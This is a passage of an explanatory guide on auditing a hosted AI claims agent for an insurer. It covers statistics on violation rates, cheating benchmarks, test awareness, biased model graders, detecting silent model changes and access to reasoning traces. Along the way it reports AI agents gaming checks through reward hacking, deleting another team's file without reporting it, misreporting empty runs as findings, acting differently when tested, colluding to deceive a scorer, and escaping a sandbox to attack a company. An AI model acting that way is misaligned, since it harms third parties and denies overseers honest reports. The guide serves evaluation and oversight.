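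A check in ordinary code can lower the rate further. The insurer could run 300 emails containing a stranger's data through the check that compares customer numbers. If it stops all of them, its miss rate is probably below 1%. If the agent writes a bad email less than 1% of the time, multiplying the two rates suggests a leak rate of around 0.01%. But this assumes that the failures are unrelated, and they may not be. For example, an email that says "the other driver has a suspended licence" contains no customer number, so the check would let it through even if it stops every email with the wrong number.

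### Why repeated runs are not independent

Auditors will rarely write 300 different scenarios when they can get the same number of results by running 30 scenarios ten times each. But repeats of one scenario tend to turn out alike. If the agent handles a two-driver accident well nine times, the tenth run will probably go well too, and it will show almost nothing about how the agent handles a case involving a father and son with the same name.

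Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent runs the results are worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 if no more alike than runs of different scenarios to 1 if they always give the same result. With 30 scenarios, ten repeats and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 5%. With ρ = 1 they count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5%. A test without violations gives no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than runs.

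The chess experiment shows how misleading repeats can be. The 20 games with the engine suggest that the model nearly always cheats, but they all used the same wording. The five later games used a different wording, and on their own they would put an upper bound of 45% on its cheating rate.

Runs can also influence one another directly if the agents share notes or a record of earlier work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated when the shared record was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of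 the others.

Of the agents that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still went on to cheat. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on new tasks. Given a different problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

The insurer should therefore clear the agent's memory between test runs, or one early violation could produce dozens of others. In production, though, the memory will fill up, so a separate set of runs should start with realistic notes from past sessions, including some that describe a shortcut a colleague took. The violation rates with and without those notes may differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

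### What published tests add

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking in 20 models, as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

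| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. The order near the top is less certain, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

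These differences matter more when a provider can change which model answers a request. In October, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to the worst model in the table. Anthropic's fallback for blocked biology requests, Opus 5, cheated more than three times as often as Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to ordinary office work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the available points. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that score as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of runs returned nothing, and it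 then reported those empty runs as a key finding about the models.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met its standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. They rank in the opposite order on Gray Swan's test. An insurer choosing between them would have to decide whether it fears dishonest work more than poor work. Neither test measured how the models handle insurance claims.

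### Why neither test predicts the insurer's rate

A cheating rate depends on the model, its harness, its instructions and the mix of tasks. Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer a chance to cheat, and most claims emails offer none, which would make the insurer's rate lower. But the insurer's agent can also leak a customer's data by mistake, which a test of cheating would not count.

Instructions alone can greatly change how often an agent breaks its rules. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and warned them that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some models switched from searching the internet for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, but some of those increases could be chance. The study's 1,518 runs work out to one per model, task and set of instructions, which gives 23 runs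 for each model under each set.

The measured rate also depends on how testers look for violations. NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It searched old transcripts with an automated tool, had people confirm each case the tool reported, and warned that the tool could have missed some. The models and test conditions also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap between 0.3% and 33% comes from missed cases, and an insurer can't treat either figure as the general rate of cheating.

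*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and gives some idea of what else goes wrong. Only 6.0% of the complaints were about reward hacking, while 43.4% were about agents doing more than anyone had asked and 17.2% were about destructive actions. These shares are rough because nobody has verified the complaints, a language model sorted them, and people who post on GitHub or Hacker News are mostly programmers. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly, since its storage example would count as a destructive action in this collection. Even so, the insurer's list of scenarios should cover much more than cheating.

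Published tests are good for choosing which models to try and which weaknesses to look for. Epoch's method is also worth copying, because any organisation can take a dozen of its own tasks, write down what it would expect of an employee and have its staff grade the results. Eleven tasks are enough to show that an agent isn't ready, but far too few to show that leaks are rare.

### When the model recognises the test

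A rule-breaking rate measured in tests is also misleading if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both the model and people did better on agент transcripts than on chats.

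Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. Frontier models have since become much more capable, so the insurer should assume that its model often recognises a crude test.

The bias can also make an agent look worse, because a model that treats a test as a game to win may cheat more than it would on real work. Hoang's prompt told GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated, and the model still used the engine. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some agents in that test broke out of their isolated environment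 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The insurer can't measure this bias well on a hosted API. A researcher with the full reasoning trace could count how often it includes a remark that the task looks artificial, but the insurer sees only a summary, which may omit such remarks. The insurer can still make its tests harder to recognise. A database full of customers called "Test Person" with claims for exactly €1,000 makes the test obvious. Engineers can copy the structure of real claims, including the spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments, and replace the personal details with plausible invented ones.

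Before release, the agent can work on copies of live requests for a few weeks while staff answer the real customers. Its drafts are never sent, but little in its input shows that this is a test. After release, staff should keep checking a random sample of the agent's emails. If the violation rate in that sample differs greatly from the rate in comparable test scenarios, the insurer should stop relying on the tests until it knows why.

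### When the model marks its own work

If a person needs five minutes to read a run, reading 3,000 runs will take 250 hours. Organisations therefore often use a model to grade the transcripts or to monitor the agent as it works. An organisation with one provider is likely to use that provider's model for this too, and that model may then favour the agent's output or miss mistakes it would also make.

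In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models could pick out their own summaries and scored them higher than other summaries that people considered just as good. The better a model was at recognising its own work, the more it favoured that work. Those models are now old, but Hong found a similar problem in Epoch's November test, where models preferred their own output to better work by people.

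A model that prefers its own prose won't necessarily excuse its own violations. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* has more direct evidence on this, and found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests of 475 runs per model, rates included 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, as reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models also failed to acknowledge what they had done. When a user challenged them, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half of the time, according to CyberScoop. An audit therefore can't rely on asking the agent whether it followed the rules. A separate grader that reads the transcript with clear instructions might be stricter.

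Shared errors are harder to spot than favouritism. Suppose the agent's model doesn't classify a claim reference as personal data, so it includes the other driver's reference in an email. A grader built on the same model will probably make the same mistake and pass the email. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider had more errors in common, but large and accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they came from different providers.

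For rules that a program can check, the insurer doesn't need model graders. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into coding tasks so that software can catch an agent that uses them, because both human inspectors and model graders can be unreliable. The insurer could do the same by giving each invented customer a unique phone number. If that number appears in anyone else's email, the agent has leaked it. These checks could miss paraphrased information, so they give a minimum count of violations.

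For everything else, people need to read a sample that includes runs the grader passed, because checking only flagged runs can't reveal the violations it missed. Say a model grader flags 30 of 3,000 runs and staff confirm 24 of them, which suggests a violation rate of 0.8%. Staff then read 300 of the 2,970 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find one more violation. That implies about ten violations among all the unflagged runs and a total rate of about 1.1%. Because this estimate relies on a single violation in 300 runs, the total rate could be as high as 2.4%.

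A grader from another developer should share fewer errors with the agent, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest it will still share some. Adding one is much easier than adopting a second provider for the agent, because the grader only reads transcripts. Tests on invented customers raise no privacy problem, but monitoring live emails would require a suitable contract with the other company, since it would receive real customers' data.

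To test whether the second grader is worth having, the insurer can have staff write 100 transcripts with known violations and give them to both graders. If each grader misses ten and their errors are unrelated, they should have only about one miss in common. If they have eight in common, the second grader catches only two violations that the first one missed, and the money would be better spent on human reviewers.

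## Testing from outside whether the model has changed

The insurer's test results describe the model it tested. If something behind the API changes in March, the violation rate measured in January may no longer be right, even though the model's name in the log stays the same.

A model often gives different answers to the same request even when it hasn't changed, so auditors can't reliably detect a change by saving one answer and comparing it with another from a month later.

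### Why identical requests get different answers

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hosted APIs often give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, attributes the nondeterminism to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to the huge number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in a batch, and the fastest order of addition depends on the size of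 the batch. The insurer's request may therefore be rounded slightly differently at a busy time than at a quiet one, although no text leaks between customers.

When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds to do what normally took 26.

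A provider could offer repeatable answers to identical prompts as a slower, more expensive option, but a customer can't add this from outside. Without it, one changed answer is no evidence that the model has changed, so the insurer has to compare many answers from before the suspected change with many from after it.

### Which settings a test can rely on

Many published tests depend on settings that reduce the randomness or reveal it, such as temperature and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which let a tester see that a word's probability has fallen from 60% to 55%. Without them, the tester would need thousands of answers to notice the change.

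The insurer can't count on any of these. Anthropic's API version of October 2026 rejects temperature settings. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a fraction of public endpoints, meaning particular models as served by particular companies, provide token probabilities. Support can also differ between models from one provider, so engineers need to recheck each setting whenever they move to a new model.

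Some endpoints accept a setting and then ignore it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 endpoints that serve open-weight models. It sent 20 prompts at temperature 0 and at temperature 1, then compared the first 16 tokens of the answers. Six endpoints appeared to ignore the temperature. The insurer could run the same test in a few minutes.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that temperature 0 or a seed can reduce variation within one snapshot, but neither guarantees that the provider is still serving that snapshot. It is safer to build tests that work with the default settings, which are probably also the ones the insurer's agent uses.

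### A fixed test suite on a schedule

Ordinary monitoring counts errors and measures response times, so it can miss changes in a model's behavior. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that recommends non-stop flights first, as instructed, but sometimes fails to do so after an unannounced model update. The software reports no error, and weeks pass before anyone connects the falling satisfaction scores with the model. *AI Assurance* recommends running a fixed set of tests continuously, not only before a release.

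The insurer could reuse the scenarios it wrote to measure violations, with a pass or fail for each run. Say the agent passes 95% of runs when the insurer first deploys it. The number of runs needed before and after a change, to have an 80% chance of noticing it at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new pass rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call the test's power.

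*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded September list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, a run that uses 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens across all its requests would cost 15 cents.

| Change in pass rate | Runs needed on each side | Cost of the later runs | Time to collect them at 20 runs a night |
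|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 | $21 | 1 week |
| 95% to 92% | 1,060 | $159 | 7–8 weeks |
| 95% to 93.5% | 3,800 | $570 | 6 months |

The last row is the case where a tenth of the insurer's requests go to a model that passes only 80% of runs, which lowers the overall pass rate from 95% to 93.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80%). Twenty runs a night cost about $1,100 a year, which is very little for an insurer. They would reveal a large drop within about a week, but a partial switch to a worse model could last half a year before the test had a good chance of catching it.

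A larger baseline reduces the number of runs needed after a change, and the insurer pays for it only once. With about 6,800 runs from before the change, the insurer would need only about 680 afterwards to detect a fall from 95% to 92%.

The insurer also has to plan for false alarms. At 5% significance, a team that checks every week will get two or three false alarms a year from a model that hasn't changed, and after a few of them, people will stop investigating. A 0.1% level would reduce this to about one every 19 years, but detecting the fall to 85% would then take about 300 runs instead of 140.

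Repeating the same scenarios does less harm here than it did when the insurer was estimating how often its agent breaks the rules, because the aim is only to see whether the results on those scenarios have changed. The insurer must also keep its instructions, tools and harness fixed, or record a new baseline each time it changes them. Otherwise it may mistake the effect of its own edit for a change in the provider's model.

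A pass rate also leaves out most of the evidence, since an email can change a lot and still pass. Researchers have tried to get more information from each answer by studying its text.

### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Most of these researchers designed their tests for a different kind of customer, one who buys access to a model through a third-party host or reseller. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and resellers called relays sell access to closed models such as Claude. Any of these sellers could save money by secretly serving something cheaper, so the tests compare the suspect endpoint with a copy that the tester trusts.

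Model Equality Testing, an early method from 2024, measured how far two collections of answers differed character by character, which made it sensitive to trivial differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that the method flagged one service's version of a Mistral model in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the method flagged the model in about 21% of trials.

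Their own test works like this:

1. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the suspect endpoint and gets one answer to each.
2. The tester runs the genuine model on a local machine and generates 100 answers to each of the same prompts.
3. The genuine model scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each word came.
4. For each prompt, the tester finds where the suspect's score ranks among the 100 genuine ones.

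If the models are the same, the suspect's answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so answers that bunch together indicate that the models differ. The test needs only one paid answer per prompt, and the prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest seller can't easily recognise them and send them to the real model.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on small open-weight models, varying the share of answers that came from a substitute. It was good at detecting hidden instructions designed to defeat a model's safeguards, with an average power of at least 0.86. It was less reliable at detecting the same model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, with an average power between 0.39 and 0.64. For 8-bit compression, average power was at most 0.13, so a seller could probably compress a model moderately without being caught.

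The method also assumes that the tester knows how the seller runs the model. Honest sellers choose different temperatures, add their own system prompts and penalise repetition, often without documenting it. Mei and colleagues, who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, designed API-TAIL to tolerate this. It scores each answer by how surprising its tokens are to the genuine model. For an answer with tokens 1 to L, the score at temperature T is

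z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is its expected value under the model at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. An honest seller's unusual settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method picks the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The permitted number, set by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, was between five and eight out of 200.

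Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses for the main study. On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then made artificial mixtures in which a substitute supplied 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing.

In the three other settings, where Qwen3.6-27B replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, power was 0.33, 0.42 and zero. This is discouraging for the insurer, because a swap between versions in the same family is the change it has most reason to expect.

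Mei and colleagues also report that the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing had no power against 10% substitution under the same conditions. This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to, because Zhu and colleagues compared a model with one known configuration, whereas the API-TAIL comparison allowed no alarms for any legitimate configuration. A test that must tolerate more variation will miss more substitution. The comparison was also run by the developers of a rival method, who adapted the older tests themselves.

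Both methods need the genuine model's weights, so neither works for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### Using the official API as the reference

KBF doesn't need access to the model's weights. Fang and colleagues ask about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where one model answers consistently but others tend to answer differently. For example, one question for GPT-5.4 is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer is 126°C. The stored answer doesn't have to be correct, because a mistake that the model repeats every time identifies it just as well.

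The tester first collects a few hundred such questions through the official API, then asks them again to see how often the official model's answers differ from its stored ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed on 1.3% of 224 questions. Allowing for chance, its true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, so the test flags a relay only if its answers differ too often for a 4.4% rate to explain. A relay whose answers differed on 5.4% of questions passed, and one whose answers differed on 13.4% was flagged.

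The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, with no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. Partial substitution was harder to detect. Even with two rounds of questions, a substitute had to supply between 15% and 55% of the answers, depending on the pair of models, for the test to detect it 95% of the time.

Fang and colleagues then checked 28 endpoints on six real relay platforms and flagged seven, six of them advertised as Claude models. A flag means that an endpoint's answers didn't match the official ones, but it doesn't identify the cause. The check could still be worthwhile for a customer who buys through a relay, since testing GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents once the questions were ready.

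### When the official API is in doubt

The insurer buys its model directly from the provider. If it suspects that API, it has no trusted copy for comparison, because even the relays get their answers from the provider. It can only compare the API's current output with its own earlier samples.

Testing may show the insurer that the answers in June differ from those in March, but it cannot show that the March answers came from the model described in the provider's system card. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found none that published enough for an outsider to link a response to the safety tests of the exact version that produced it. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but an outsider has to trust the provider that the named version produced the response.

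The comparison also needs earlier samples, which the insurer can't collect after a complaint. It should collect them when it deploys a model and again when it moves to a new one. If the service is already faulty when it collects them, the fault becomes part of the baseline. Replacing the baseline every month is also risky, because a slow decline could pass every monthly comparison. Keeping the original answers alongside the latest ones avoids this.

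The method that Chauvin and colleagues propose, called B3IT, needs only earlier samples. It searches for inputs on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the model gives two tokens scores that differ by d. If no other token is in contention, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the scores are tied, each token appears half of the time. If a small update moves the scores apart by 0.01, the higher-scoring token's probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the insurer would need about 630,000 answers on each side to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few dozen answers would be plenty. For inputs without a tie, a low temperature instead hides a small change, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

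Ties are easy to find. B3IT sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most of the commercial APIs tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that reads only text.

The method has two drawbacks for the insurer. It depends on a very low temperature, so it can't work where the API rejects that setting. It is also sensitive to changes that may not matter, such as a different type of graphics chip. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to run the full test suite early, but not to accuse the provider of wrongdoing.

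KBF's questions are an alternative that doesn't depend on temperature. Fang and colleagues got the right verdict through three coding agents that didn't let them control the temperature. They also used the questions as the insurer would, to compare endpoints with their own past results. All 16 endpoints still matched their March 2026 baselines after seven weeks. By week nine, one Qwen model's disagreement had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and its official API showed the same shift. In September they retested 11 endpoints and found that GLM-5's disagreement had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

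Something about GLM-5 had almost certainly changed, but the result doesn't show what changed or whether the model had got worse at useful work. Anyone who used the March answers to check a relay in September might have accused an honest seller. KBF is also designed to be tolerant. All nine compressed versions that Fang and colleagues tried passed the test, so a provider that compressed its own model might pass as well.

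The insurer can sometimes get a partial reference by buying the same model from a second cloud company. If the model does worse on the test suite on one platform, the likely cause is a fault in how that platform serves it. Fang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave very similar answers through five routes, with disagreement between 5.75% and 6.44%, so platforms that serve the model faithfully can be close enough to compare. The comparison won't reveal a change that the provider makes everywhere at once.

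Before large-scale testing, the insurer should read its contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers' terms restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

### How real changes came to light

Providers rarely explain in detail what went wrong with a hosted model. Anthropic has done so twice, and its accounts show how long a degradation can last even when the provider has full access to its own systems.

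| What changed | Started | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| A server setting put stray characters into answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the most probable token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9–18 days |
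| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| A new instruction told the model to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one of the 2025 faults, a routing error, at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the routing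 error began.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final answer still passes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

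Suppose the insurer's test runs passed 80% of the time on the wrong servers instead of 95%. With 0.8% of traffic going to those servers, the overall pass rate would have fallen by about a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting that would have taken more than 500,000 runs before the change and as many after it. With 16% going to them, as in the worst hour, about 1,600 runs before and 1,600 after would have been enough, but all the later runs would have had to fall within that hour. Nightly tests could have missed it altogether, which is a good reason to spread the runs over the day.

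The stray characters would have been far easier to catch. Some answers to English prompts had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and a few lines of code can search every outgoing email for those. Checks like this take very little computation and cover all of the insurer's traffic rather than a sample. Anthropic has since added a similar check to its deployment process.

Testing on a second platform would also have been informative, because misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud, and the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. These overall rates understate what some customers experienced. Routing was sticky, so a conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to return to it, and one claims handler could have received repeated bad responses while a colleague noticed nothing.

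In the 2026 episode, the models and the API were working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork. None of these changes would have affected an insurer that called the API from its own harness. They might have affected an insurer that had built its agent on the SDK, but testing the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

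Anthropic had told users when it lowered the default reasoning level, and it restored the old default after they said they preferred it. The deleted reasoning was caused by a bug that occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it made the model forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Users again noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it, and Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the causes.

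The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. The insurer would need about 1,060 runs of its suite to notice a fall of three points from 95%, so it is unlikely to catch such a change within four days unless it pays for hundreds of runs a day.

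Both episodes suggest that the insurer should treat its own staff as part of the test. Claims handlers read far more of the agent's emails than any nightly test suite will produce. If they can flag a bad draft with one click, and the harness saves the full request and response with each flag, the insurer can count the flags weekly and send the provider examples it can investigate.

The insurer should also save the provider's status notices, though they may explain little. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which affected three of its API services. Customers couldn't tell from the first notice whether the answers had got worse or only slower. Still, an insurer whose pass rate fell that morning would have had a plausible cause to ask OpenAI about.

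When an alarm sounds, engineers should vary one thing at a time. They can rerun the suite with last month's version of the harness, then with the same model on another cloud, then with an older snapshot if the provider still offers one. *AI Assurance* considers a simultaneous change of model and prompt the riskiest case, because nobody can tell which caused the result. If the old harness gets the same poor score, the insurer's recent edits are probably not to blame. If only one cloud is affected, the fault probably lies in how that platform serves the model. If the score has fallen everywhere, the insurer has good evidence, with dates and examples, of a change on the provider's side, but would have to ask the provider what it was.

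## Finding out why the agent acted as it did

The policyholder will want to know why the agent put another customer's data in her email. To find out, the insurer can rerun the request hundreds of times, changing one part of it at a time, and see which changes affect how often the agent makes this mistake. This is slower than reading the reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, but it works better. On a hosted API the insurer never receives the trace, and recent experiments suggest that it might not contain the explanation anyway.

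### What customers receive

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the reasoning trace. Instead, they provide a summary and an encrypted copy that the customer can store but not read.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the customer receives a summary of the reasoning written by a different model from the one they requested. Anthropic's newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no readable reasoning unless the customer changes a setting. OpenAI also omits summaries unless the customer asks for them, and may require an organisation to complete verification first. Google's summaries can be empty if, for example, the model did little reasoning, according to *Gemini thinking*.

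| Provider | Readable text | Default | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary by a different model | Nothing on newer models; a summary on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | In the `signature` field of each reasoning block |
| OpenAI | A summary, on models that support one | Nothing | In `encrypted_content`, when OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Google | A summary, sometimes empty | Depends on a setting | In a `signature` field, always present |

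Anthropic charges the same whether or not it returns a summary of the model's reasoning. Omitting the summary mainly lets answers start sooner, which hardly matters for an email, so the insurer should turn summaries on before the agent goes live. The setting applies to each request when the harness sends it, so the insurer can't get a summary later for a request sent with summaries off.

A log entry without reasoning text can mean three things. If the response had no reasoning block, the model answered without reasoning first. An empty block means the model reasoned but the settings hid the summary. A block labelled `redacted_thinking` contains reasoning that Anthropic withheld on safety grounds. The harness should store the blocks themselves so that an auditor can tell these cases apart.

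Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When summaries are on, Anthropic returns these updates in the same kind of block as the reasoning, with nothing to distinguish them. An auditor could easily mistake "Found the claim, now writing to the customer" for part of the model's reasoning.

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* directed customers who needed the full thinking output of Claude 4 models, "in rare cases", to its sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking* directed customers on its own platform to their account team as late as January 2026. Anthropic makes no such offer on its current page and states there that no display setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI says it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. An insurer with a large contract can still ask for raw traces, but it should not promise them to a regulator unless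 it has a written right to receive them.

### How the encrypted copy travels

It seems odd to send customers text that they are not supposed to read. The cryptographer Matthew Green noticed this while setting up an agent of his own, and Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, explains that the provider often doesn't store the conversation between requests. In the claims agent, the model reasons before it asks for the database query, and needs that reasoning again when the rows come back in a second request. The insurer's harness has to carry it:

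1. The model generates its reasoning and the query call on the provider's server.
2. The server encrypts the reasoning with a key that only the provider holds, and includes the result in its response.
3. The harness runs the query, then sends back the rows together with the encrypted block, unchanged.
4. The server checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and puts the reasoning back into the model's prompt.

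Without the key, the insurer has only a string of random-looking characters. Google's *Thought signatures* describes much the same round trip for Gemini.

Green tried to break the scheme and found that any change to a block produced an error, but an unaltered block worked even in a different customer's account. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. When Green sent the block containing that reasoning from another account, the model there wrote out the number. Both providers have since restricted reuse across accounts. Anthropic's newest models can read blocks only from the same account or a linked one, and OpenAI removes reasoning that came from another organisation.

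His experiment implies that the insurer's archive of encrypted blocks probably contains customers' personal data, which the insurer cannot read, search or selectively erase. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, advises anyone who removes personal data from a conversation to remove every later reasoning block too. Removing the blocks protects the customer but destroys evidence. While a complaint is open, the insurer has good reason to keep them, because it needs them for an exact rerun and the provider might agree to decrypt them if it still had the key.

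Most other models also can't use a block. After a refusal, none of the fallback models Anthropic permits can read the first model's reasoning. If a fallback model wrote the policyholder's email, it did so without the first model's reasoning about the claim, and that could be why it made the mistake.

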